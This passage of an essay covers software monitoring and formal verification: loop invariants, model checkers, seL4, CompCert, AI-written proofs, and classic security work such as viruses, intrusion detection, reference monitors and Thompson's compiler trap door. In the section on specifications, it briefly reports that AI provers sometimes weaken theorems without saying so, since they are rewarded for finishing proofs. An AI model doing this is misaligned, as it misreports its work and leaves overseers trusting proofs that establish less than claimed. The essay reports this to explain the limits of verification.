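Software can depend on assumptions that no monitor can check. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth in Australia made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and its software assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby points out that a monitor couldn't simply have checked this assumption, since there is often no way to tell that a component is faulty.

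Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, extends the case for certification to autonomous systems that contain language models. Nobody can verify how such a model reaches its decisions, so he proposes that regulators accept monitors of its outputs, along with statistical measures of confidence, as part of the evidence for safety. He presents this as a research agenda rather than a tested method, and says certification standards would have to change to allow it. He also wants monitors that predict violations, possibly with a language model's help, but warns that a language model may be too slow for this in a car or a surgical robot.

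## Formal verification: what a proof covers and what it assumes

A monitor checks only the current run, whereas a proof covers every run in advance. But Bentley's program for binary search failed on very large arrays even though his proof of it was valid, because the proof relied on an assumption about integers that was false on the machine. To judge a proof about a program, a reader has to know exactly what it establishes and what it assumes.

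### Loops and invariants

Much of the work in a proof about a program concerns its loops, because a loop may run any number of times. This program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

With n = 4, the variables have these values each time execution reaches the `while` line:

| i | s | i(i + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
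| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns agree, which suggests an invariant: whenever execution reaches the `while` line, s = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n. Here is a proof for every whole number n from 0 upwards:

1. At the start, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds and the loop goes round again. Then i was less than n, so i + 1 is at most n. The loop adds i + 1 to s, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the invariant with i + 1 in place of i, so it still holds.
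3. The loop ends only when i is no longer less than n. Since i is also at most n, i equals n, and s = n(n + 1)/2.

The loop must end, because n − i falls by 1 in every round and never goes below 0.

This proof assumes integers with no size limit. A signed 32-bit integer can hold the sum for n = 65,535, which is 2,147,450,880, but not the sum for n = 65,536. A proof for 32-bit integers would need the extra condition that n is at most 65,535.

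An invariant is *inductive* if it holds when the loop starts and every round that begins with it true also ends with it true. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues explain in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that a tool can check an inductive invariant without looking at the rest of the program. Some true conditions are not inductive. In this loop, s is never 7, but knowing only that s is not 7 now doesn't show that it won't be 7 after the next round. If i and s were both 3, the next round would make s equal to 7. The loop never reaches that combination, but proving this takes the stronger invariant s = i(i + 1)/2. Checking such an invariant is usually much easier than finding one, and no algorithm can find one for every loop that has one.

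The Collatz problem gives a loop that is just as short:

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

It is easy to prove that n is 1 if the loop ends, because the loop has no other way out. But nobody has proved that it ends for every positive whole number. The proof for the sum relied on a quantity that falls in every round, and nobody has found one here. The number n doesn't always fall. Starting from 27, it goes to 82, then 41, then 124, and climbs as high as 9,232 before reaching 1 after 111 steps. Researchers have used computers to test every starting number up to at least 2^68, and the loop ended every time.

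### Model checking, abstract interpretation and proof assistants

People can do this algebra by hand for five lines of code, but not for five thousand, so they use tools.

A *model checker* explores every state that a model of a program can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. Suppose two programs share a printer, and each checks that the printer is free before marking it as busy. A model checker tries every order in which their steps can occur. In one order, both programs check before either marks the printer as busy, so both start printing. Tests could miss this fault for years because it depends on exact timing. The model checker also produces the sequence of steps that leads to the fault, which helps developers fix it. The main difficulty is the number of states, so developers often check only a simplified design, or only runs up to a certain length.

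*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces the values in a program with descriptions of them, such as the range in which a variable lies. If x is between −3 and 3, an analyser that multiplies the ranges concludes that x × x is between −9 and 9. This includes every value that can occur, so the analysis is sound, but it also includes negative numbers, which can't occur. If the program then takes the square root of x × x, the analyser raises a false alarm. Better descriptions remove many such alarms, and the programmer doesn't have to supply invariants, because the analyser works out its own. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of errors such as division by zero. (The fuel system that failed in 2005 was separate.)

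With a *proof assistant*, a person or a program writes a proof in a formal language, and a small checker called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) traces the idea to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. Well-known proof assistants today include Rocq, Isabelle and Lean. They can express almost any property a mathematician can state, but somebody has to find the proof. The proof's author can be careless or even dishonest, because the kernel should reject any proof with a false step. A reader who trusts the kernel only has to study the theorem and its definitions, as with the five-state busy beaver.

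### What proofs used to cost

The best-known proof about a large program concerns seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. An operating system kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. By zoep's figures, the proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of C, and about 435 lines of C per person-year.

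CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Its proof establishes that the translated program behaves as the C source requires. zoep puts the effort at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. The language Dafny reduces this work by passing conditions to automatic solvers, but programmers still often have to supply loop invariants and other hints, which few know how to write.

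Language models have made proofs much faster to write. zoep had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of a compiler was correct. The model produced 7,800 lines in about four days, whereas a comparable proof had taken zoep several months by hand. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the model adapted a technique from that earlier proof, and zoep explained the reasoning when it got stuck.

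In May 2026, AI provers still seemed considerably limited. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean and gave some of the proofs to AI systems. The systems handled routine steps well, such as splitting a proof into cases, but people still had to find the loop invariants and write the specifications. Klaus and colleagues stress that their sample was small, with only two complete theorems from one of the AI provers.

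### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

A much larger project followed on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that take some bytes and pass them to part of the library. Claude helped to turn the tests into theorems with this form:

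For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, where fuzz tests feed data into a library, and that the work took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them.

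Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000, according to RBC-Ukraine. The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but Claude's proofs establish a weaker property. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves correctly, while Claude's show only that programs don't crash, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the theorem.

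A proof that a program never crashes can miss the kind of logic bug that fuzzing almost always missed in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), the December comparison of four methods. But the proof also covers failed assertions, so developers can write a rule into the program as an assertion and have it proved for every input.

The project found bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. In one, a counter fell below zero during decompression, which could make the program write outside the permitted memory. In another, a program could read outside the permitted range if file operations happened in a particular order. RBC-Ukraine also lists a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code, but those proofs don't protect anyone still running the old version.

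The theorems are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But they only cover programs compiled for RISC-V, and most phones and servers use other families of processors, which need different instructions. The model also assumes a single thread (the program does one thing at a time), a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified description of how Linux responds. None of the 239 theorems would cover a bug that appears only when two threads interfere with each other.

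Claude attempted more than the 239 entry points. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, along with proofs for those that needed no changes and some of the components readers have to trust. This should let outsiders test the claims. Even so, the project suggests rapid progress since May on the step that Klaus and colleagues had to do by hand, because proofs about real libraries must handle many loops.

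### Specifications that leave something out

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything it assumes without proving. This includes the model of the hardware, the proof checker and any unverified code the program relies on. A verified system can fail if the specification is wrong, if the model differs from the real program or machine, or if something else in the trusted base is faulty.

A protocol that has been proved secure can still be open to attack if the specification leaves something out. This happened with WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh secret key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that works without revealing the key or defeating the identity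 check.

The device starts using the key when it receives the third message. It encrypts each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and a packet counter, so each packet gets a different stream. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the device encrypt new packets with streams it has already used.

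Write p and q for two packets, k for the stream that encrypts both, and ⊕ for the operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The attacker sees p ⊕ k and q ⊕ k. Combining them cancels k:

(p ⊕ k) ⊕ (q ⊕ k) = p ⊕ q

An attacker who can guess p, perhaps because it is a standard request, can work out q without learning the key. The proof remained valid, but it did not show that a device never uses the same key with the same counter twice, and its model left out the moment when the device installs the key. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the repaired protocol that covers the counters.

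A specification can also be too weak to exclude useless programs. In one example from Klaus and colleagues, an AI prover proved that a function's result never exceeds either of two limits. Both limits matter to the cryptography, but a function that always returned 0 would also stay within them. Such theorems are still useful, but they don't prove that the function is correct.

Some theorems have conditions that can never be met, so proving them establishes nothing. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from the benchmark FaithformBench, which gave a language model this false step to write in Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model wrote a theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem has no counterexample, and Lean accepts a proof of it. In another study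 they cite, 89.5% of an AI system's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in concluding that specifications need expert attention. Their examples do support that conclusion. They also note that an AI system has an incentive to weaken a theorem if its training or instructions reward it for finishing the proof. zoep praises the speed of these systems but also reports that they sometimes weaken theorems without mentioning it.

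Mathematicians can guard against this when a theorem already has an accepted formal statement. After Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reported that a separate program had confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. It also reported that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not assumed what it was supposed to prove. Most software has no such reference statement. As Metz puts it in *Cyber Defence*, someone first has to write down how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

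### Models that differ from the real thing

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that work on most modern processors. The best-known version gets around the bounds check, the same kind of check that stopped Java's binary search:

```
if x < length:
    y = table[a[x] * 4096]
```

According to the processor's instruction manual, the second line runs only if x is within the array `a`. But a processor that is waiting for the value of `length` may predict that the check will succeed and start on the second line early. If an attacker has chosen an x outside the array, the processor reads a secret byte from elsewhere in memory and uses it to choose an entry of `table`. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the chosen entry stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker can then time how long each entry of `table` takes to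 read. If entry 83 × 4096 is much faster than the others, the secret byte was 83.

A proof that a program never reads outside its array can be correct in a model where each instruction takes effect in order and there is no cache. Nearly all proofs about software used such models, because a model that included every detail of a processor would be too complicated, and manufacturers don't publish most of those details. Some authors said what they had left out. For example, when the seL4 team proved in 2013 that their kernel can prevent information from passing between programs, they stated that the proof didn't cover leaks through timing.

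The model of the program can be wrong too. A proof tool for Lean can't read a program in another language, so someone has to translate it. Tolmach and Klaus warn that if a language model does this, the result is only its interpretation of the code. They describe a test in which Claude had to model etcd, a database whose servers use a method called Raft to agree on the order of changes. Claude's model was essentially the one in the original Raft paper and had little connection to etcd's code, yet it passed every check. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept all the votes it had received, though the real program replaces old votes with new ones. Across the leading AI systems, the models they wrote scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

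Anything proved about these models might also be true of the programs, but nobody could know without comparing the two. A translation program that follows fixed rules is more reliable, because developers can find a mistaken rule and correct it once for all programs. Even so, Klaus and colleagues used one such program, Hax, only for a restricted kind of function, because other researchers had found that its translations sometimes differ from the original Rust.

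Tolmach and Klaus recommend testing the model when nobody can prove it correct. If the model can run, a tester can give it and the real program the same generated inputs and compare the results. This has the same limits as any other testing, but it checks whether the model matches the program, which the proof can only assume.

### Checkers, compilers and runtimes

The rest of the trusted base is mostly ordinary software, which can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that briefly let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture pass in the summer of 2026. If that brief account is right, the bug was in the one part that every Lean proof depends on.

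Such bugs seem to be rare, and writing several versions of the kernel is a good defence against them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have done this for Lean in different languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to occur in more than one version. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for some caution, since separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places. But a kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, unlike most programs people verify with it.

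A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler, itself a large program, translates the code correctly. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's search for logic bugs found a previously unknown one in the Rust compiler. Developers can remove this assumption by using a verified compiler, as CompCert's users do, or by proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Both approaches require more proof and shrink the trusted base, but neither eliminates it, because even a proof about compiled instructions needs a description of what the processor does with them.

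Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and files while a Lean program runs, is also part of the trusted base. In 2026, kirancodes found a bug there by fuzzing lean-zip, a verified library that compresses and decompresses data, and described it in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. AI agents had written the library's code and proofs. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

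kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing would reveal that anyone had verified the code, and told a Claude agent to look for faults. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of more than 105 million runs. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but did find one in the runtime.

The cause is an integer overflow, like the one in binary search. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for its own records. The sum is a 64-bit number, so if n is 2^64 − 1, it wraps round to 23, and the runtime reserves 23 bytes for data that may be far longer. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if the size of its compressed data is falsely given as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it may have affected any verified program that reads a file using a length it hasn't checked.

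The fuzzers also found that a similar file could make lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The fault was in the code that reads ZIP file headers, and nobody had written any theorems about that code. The theorem about compressing and decompressing couldn't have helped, because it only covers data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any data.

### What testers find in verified programs

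*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Xuejun Yang and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested.

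Csmith found errors in CompCert too. Several were in its front end, the stage that reads the C source, which nobody had verified yet. Others came from its model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler could produce an instruction with an offset such as −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits that the processor allows for it. The model didn't include this limit, so the proof succeeded despite the error. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction. But in the verified stages, Yang and colleagues found none of the errors that they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time testing CompCert, its newest version was the only compiler that Csmith couldn't cause to translate a program wrongly.

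Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at three verified systems in which several computers cooperate, such as by keeping copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
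| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. In one case, the verified code relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. The bugs in the tools could make a failed verification look like a successful one. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols the computers use to cooperate, which are hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs.

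The bugs in lean-zip, CompCert and the three distributed systems were all outside what anyone had proved. Defenders of verification, such as kirancodes, writing about lean-zip, make this point to the programmers who take such findings as evidence that verification doesn't deliver what it promises. Their defense can be tested. If proofs were worth little in practice, six years of processor time should have turned up at least a few errors in the verified parts of CompCert, but it turned up none.

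The evidence from lean-zip is weaker than that from CompCert. The fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design already prevents most memory errors in programs written in it. A Lean library with no theorems might have done nearly as well. Csmith, by contrast, tested for wrong translations, which CompCert's proof rules out.

But a crash affects users the same way whether its cause lies inside or outside the proof. People run whole systems, and an attacker will look for the part that nobody verified. A good proof lists its assumptions, which helps people find that part. Fonseca and colleagues used this information to build a testing toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

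## How computer security deals with programs it cannot predict

An ordinary bug does harm only if someone happens to trigger it, but in computer security someone may have written the program to do harm, or may be searching for an input that makes it do so. People still want to run programs written by strangers, so security specialists have had to find ways to manage the risk from programs whose behaviour nobody can predict. Early research on computer viruses showed why they can't rely on examining each program before it runs.

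### Viruses and perfect detectors

Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student, wrote a virus in November 1983 to demonstrate at a security seminar. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. An infected program runs with all the rights of the person who starts it, so the virus can reach that person's files too. In each of five trials on a shared Unix computer, Cohen's virus gave him full rights to the system in less than an hour, and once in under five minutes.

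No program can identify every virus without error. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proves this with the same trick as the proof about halting. Suppose that `is_virus(p)` always returns the right answer, and consider this program:

```
def contradictory():
    if not is_virus(contradictory):
        infect_another_program()
```

A program can run a virus detector, `is_virus`, on itself and infect another program exactly when the detector returns false. Either answer is then wrong, so every detector must miss some virus, raise a false alarm about some harmless program, or fail to answer.

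Cohen thought that a suitable detector could still catch any particular virus. His own example began with the line 1234567, and a scanner could look for that line. But Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, describe a virus that no detector identifies without error, even if its author has a sample and understands it completely. The virus does the following:

1. It runs a subroutine, stored inside it, on its own text.
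2. If the subroutine returns true, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it makes a copy of itself with a random program in place of the subroutine, and then stops.

In the original, the subroutine always returns false, so the virus spreads. Any program can turn up as the subroutine in a later copy, including any detector written for this virus. If the detector reports that the copy containing it is infected, that copy stops without spreading, so it isn't a virus and the report is a false alarm. If the detector reports that the copy is clean, the copy spreads, and the detector has missed a virus.

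For each detector, Cohen's proof constructs a different program that the detector misclassifies, so every virus might still have some detector that classifies it correctly. Chess and White rule this out with a single virus that no detector classifies correctly.

This virus would be easy to catch in practice. All its copies share the same text around the subroutine, so a scanner that looks for that text misses none of them. The scanner raises false alarms only about programs that contain the whole virus but happen not to spread, and as Chess and White point out, no user would object to those. Users want a scanner that raises few false alarms about programs that are on somebody's computer, and neither proof shows that this is impossible. The proofs do justify dismissing, without further study, any claim that a product detects all viruses, known and unknown, with no errors.

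Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that security specialists have to redefine their problems and aim for solutions that work well in practice. One option is to monitor what a program does. A monitor that stops every attempt to change a program file will never miss an infection that works this way, but it will also stop software updates and compilers, which change program files for good reasons. Cohen notes that a compiler producing a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus. To allow the compiler and block the virus, the monitor would have to evaluate the text that each one writes, which brings back the problem of predicting what a program will do. Cohen therefore suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses, and reporting events that are rare in normal use.

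### Watching for intruders

Intrusion detection puts this suggestion into practice. Denning (1987) describes a model based on the hypothesis that break-ins and other abuse show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records, which are its log of who did what. The system builds a statistical profile of how each user or program normally uses each file or device, and raises an alarm when new records don't fit the profile. For example, it might flag a clerk who usually opens about twenty files a day but has opened three thousand in one night. The model doesn't depend on knowing how the intruder got in.

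The same approach works on single programs. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded the requests that several common Unix programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. They found that short sequences of these requests distinguish normal runs from abnormal ones fairly well. A sequence absent from normal runs is a reason for suspicion, as is an unrecorded path through the code in Rushby's scheme for aircraft software.

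*Anomaly detection* looks for unusual behaviour, while *signature detection* looks for patterns of known attacks, as a virus scanner does. Signature detection has trouble with new attacks. Anomaly detection can catch them, but attackers may evade it by imitating normal behaviour.

Both kinds face a problem with arithmetic that Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), works through. He imagines a small office whose computers produce a million audit records a day. He groups them into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumes that two of the events are intrusions. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of intrusions and raises a false alarm about only 0.1% of harmless events. It sounds excellent, but on an average day it produces:

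- 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 real alarms
- 99,998 × 0.001 = about 100 false alarms

Only 1.98 of about 102 alarms are real, or roughly 2%. In general, if a share h of events is hostile, the detector catches a share d of those, and it raises a false alarm about a share f of the rest, then the proportion of alarms that are real is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

When h is tiny, f matters far more than d. A detector that caught every intrusion would still be right in only about 2% of its alarms. Fewer false alarms make a much larger difference:

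| False alarms per harmless event | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 66% |

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggest that most stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false. He concludes that, to be useful in this office, a detector can raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 events.

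When he compared this requirement with published test results, some detectors, including all the anomaly detectors, produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms. A few others, including some that watched system calls, came close to the requirement, though he doubted whether the results would carry over to other settings. Detection rates also fell sharply for new attacks.

A day without alarms is also weak evidence that no attack occurred. In Axelsson's example office, a broken detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 99,998 of every 100,000 events correctly, because only two are part of an attack.

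His figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If two events in every 1,000 were hostile, about two-thirds of the alarms from the detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be real. This suggests running a second check on the detector's alarms. Suppose the second check catches 99% of real intrusions and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. Of the 102 alarms, it would pass on about two real ones and one false one. This calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently. If an unusual but harmless event, such as an office move, causes errors in both checks, the second removes few of the false alarms.

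### The reference monitor

Enforcing fixed limits on what each program may access is much easier than detecting intrusions, which requires telling hostile behaviour from harmless behaviour. Anderson recommended such limits in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some would write and run their own programs. Anderson assumed that one of these people was hostile, and asked what would stop that person from reading everyone else's files.

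His answer was a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list might allow a clerk to read and change the payroll file, and allow an auditor only to read it. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter the mechanism could switch it off.
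- It must check every access. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements as well.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer then in use. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But whenever a program asked the operating system to read or write a file, the operating system did the work with this protection mostly turned off. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were therefore part of the security mechanism, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Attempts to break in had succeeded several times.

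The third requirement connects monitoring with proof. Anderson wanted a mathematical proof that the monitor's design is secure, and a demonstration that the finished program matches the design. Engineers can attempt this without knowing anything about the programs that will run under the monitor. Those programs may be hostile or as hard to predict as the Goldbach program, but the proof only has to cover the monitor, which the engineers wrote themselves and kept small for this purpose. The seL4 kernel is a modern example.

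Anderson didn't think that hiring people to attack a system could show that it was secure. The results depend on how good the attackers are, and repairing the flaws they find doesn't mean that none are left. Every team he knew of had succeeded, but he wrote that if a team failed, one could say only that the system's security was unknown.

Many security tools in use today fall short of his requirements. Anthropic (2026) lists vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software, including flaws in ClamAV, which scans files for viruses, in Suricata, which watches networks for intrusions, and in Firecracker and runc, which confine programs. One of the ClamAV flaws, an integer overflow in the code that opens compressed files, can make the scanner write outside the memory set aside for the data, so an attacker could use a file to attack the scanner examining it.

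The list also shows that repairs can be slow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the developers of 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629 of those findings. Some of the reports may be false alarms, but outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. If vulnerabilities accumulate faster than developers can fix them, limiting what a compromised program can do becomes more important.

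### What confinement leaves open

A reference monitor enforces only the rules that people give it. In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a computer that followed the Bell–LaPadula rules, which military systems used to protect secrets. Under these rules, nobody may read a file above their clearance or write to a file below it, so secrets can't flow downwards. Information can still flow upwards, so a user with a high clearance can run a program, including a virus, that a user with a low clearance wrote.

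Cohen had never used that type of computer before, but his virus infected its first program after 18 hours of work. After 26 hours, he demonstrated it to administrators and security officers, and it moved from a lower security level to a higher one. The virus exploited no flaw in the system. The rules allowed every step, so even a perfect reference monitor enforcing them would have let it through. The specification had a gap, much like the one in the proof about Wi-Fi, because the rules protected secrecy but didn't cover infection.

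Stricter rules make a system less useful. Cohen argues that tracing exactly where information has gone is impractical, so workable rules must err on the side of caution and forbid some harmless sharing. He expected systems with such rules to drift towards isolation, which he thought was the only provably safe policy at the time. Isolation protects a computer from viruses, but it also prevents all useful exchange with other computers.

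Between these extremes, engineers can isolate the parts of a system that matter most. The US defence research agency DARPA tried this on a helicopter in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. According to Brookings, DARPA invited expert hackers to break into the helicopter's flight control software, and they tried repeatedly but never gained control. Brookings calls this unusual, because experienced hackers with direct access to software almost always find a way in.

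The aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Only part of its software was verified. The main verified component was seL4, which divided a computer on board into separate compartments, one of which ran the camera on ordinary, unverified Linux. The hackers started with control of the camera's compartment, which is more access than an outsider would normally have, but they couldn't get out of it to interfere with the software that the helicopter needed to fly. The seL4 developers describe a later test in February 2017, in which the attacks took place in flight with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

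By Anderson's reasoning, the hackers' failure would show little on its own. It means more alongside a proof, because their attack tested the proof's assumptions, such as that the engineers set up the compartments correctly and that the hardware behaves like the model. The seL4 proof covers only the separation between compartments, so a mistake in the flight software could still crash the helicopter even if nobody attacked it.

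### What reading the source code doesn't settle

Anderson warned that developers of a secure system also had to worry about their tools. A compiler could contain a hidden "trap door", so he wanted developers either to certify the compiler or to check its output independently. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how serious this problem is in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

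Suppose that Thompson wants to be able to log in to any Unix computer. He could put a secret password into the login program, but anyone who read its source code would see it. He could instead change the compiler so that it inserts the password whenever it compiles the login program. Now the login program's source is clean, but someone might read the compiler's source. The compiler is itself a program that an earlier version of the compiler has to compile, and this makes a further step possible:

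1. Thompson adds a second rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both rules.
2. He compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
3. He deletes both rules from the source.

From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean, yet every newly compiled login program accepts Thompson's password. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the installed version puts the rules back into the new one. Thompson concludes that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it.

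Thompson's lecture shows that reading the source isn't enough. David A. Wheeler developed another check in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He compiles the compiler's clean source with a second compiler, written by other people. The result should behave exactly as the source specifies, so he uses it to compile the same source again. This should reproduce the official compiler bit for bit, unless the official compiler contains hidden rules, in which case the two versions will differ. The method fails only if the second compiler contains the same hidden rules, which is unlikely if the people who wrote it had nothing to do with Thompson. It also doesn't show whether the source itself is free of faults.

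Another way is to examine the compiled program. Security researchers have worked on this idea since the 1990s, and Anthropic and Theorem used it to prove that some compiled libraries never crash.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which anyone who supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The recipient first publishes the safety rules. A small tool reads the compiled program and works out a mathematical condition that is true only if the program keeps the rules. The supplier sends a proof of that condition, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

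A *packet filter* is a good example. It is a small program that examines each packet arriving from a network and decides whether to keep it. Suppose that the rule is never to read outside the packet, and that a filter first checks that the packet has at least 14 bytes and then reads the byte at position 12. Positions start from 0, so for a packet of n bytes the condition is:

if n ≥ 14, then 0 ≤ 12 < n.

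This is easy to prove. Suppose someone alters the filter on its way to the recipient so that it reads position 20. The condition becomes "if n ≥ 14, then 0 ≤ 20 < n", which is false for a packet of 14 bytes, so no valid proof exists and the recipient's computer rejects the filter. If the altered filter reads position 13 instead, it might still pass with a suitable proof, but then it is safe. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone has tampered with it.

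Proof-carrying code leaves the hard work of finding a proof to the program's supplier. Once the recipient has checked the proof, the program can run at full speed without a monitor. In Necula and Lee's experiments, packet filters with proofs ran faster than filters that relied on the usual protections of the time. The recipient still has to trust the proof checker and the tool that works out what the proof must show.

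The method partly answers Thompson, because the proof is about the compiled program and holds even if the compiler was compromised. But it guarantees only that the program follows the published rules. A login program that accepts a secret password doesn't read outside its memory, so it would pass a check for memory errors. To exclude the password, somebody would have to write a specification of who may log in.

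Linux uses a related method on a very large scale. Its *eBPF* system lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. A fault in one could crash the whole computer, so the kernel's verifier examines each program before it runs. The verifier follows the paths through the program without relying on a supplied proof, using a form of abstract interpretation to track the range of each value. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is allowed and that the program will stop. Until 2019 it ensured that programs would stop by forbidding loops. It now accepts a loop if it can follow every iteration without exceeding a limit on the number of instructions it examines.

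The verifier rejects some harmless programs. Suppose that a table has ten entries, at positions 0 to 9, and that a program does this with a number x between 0 and 9:

```
y = 9 - x
read table[x + y]
```

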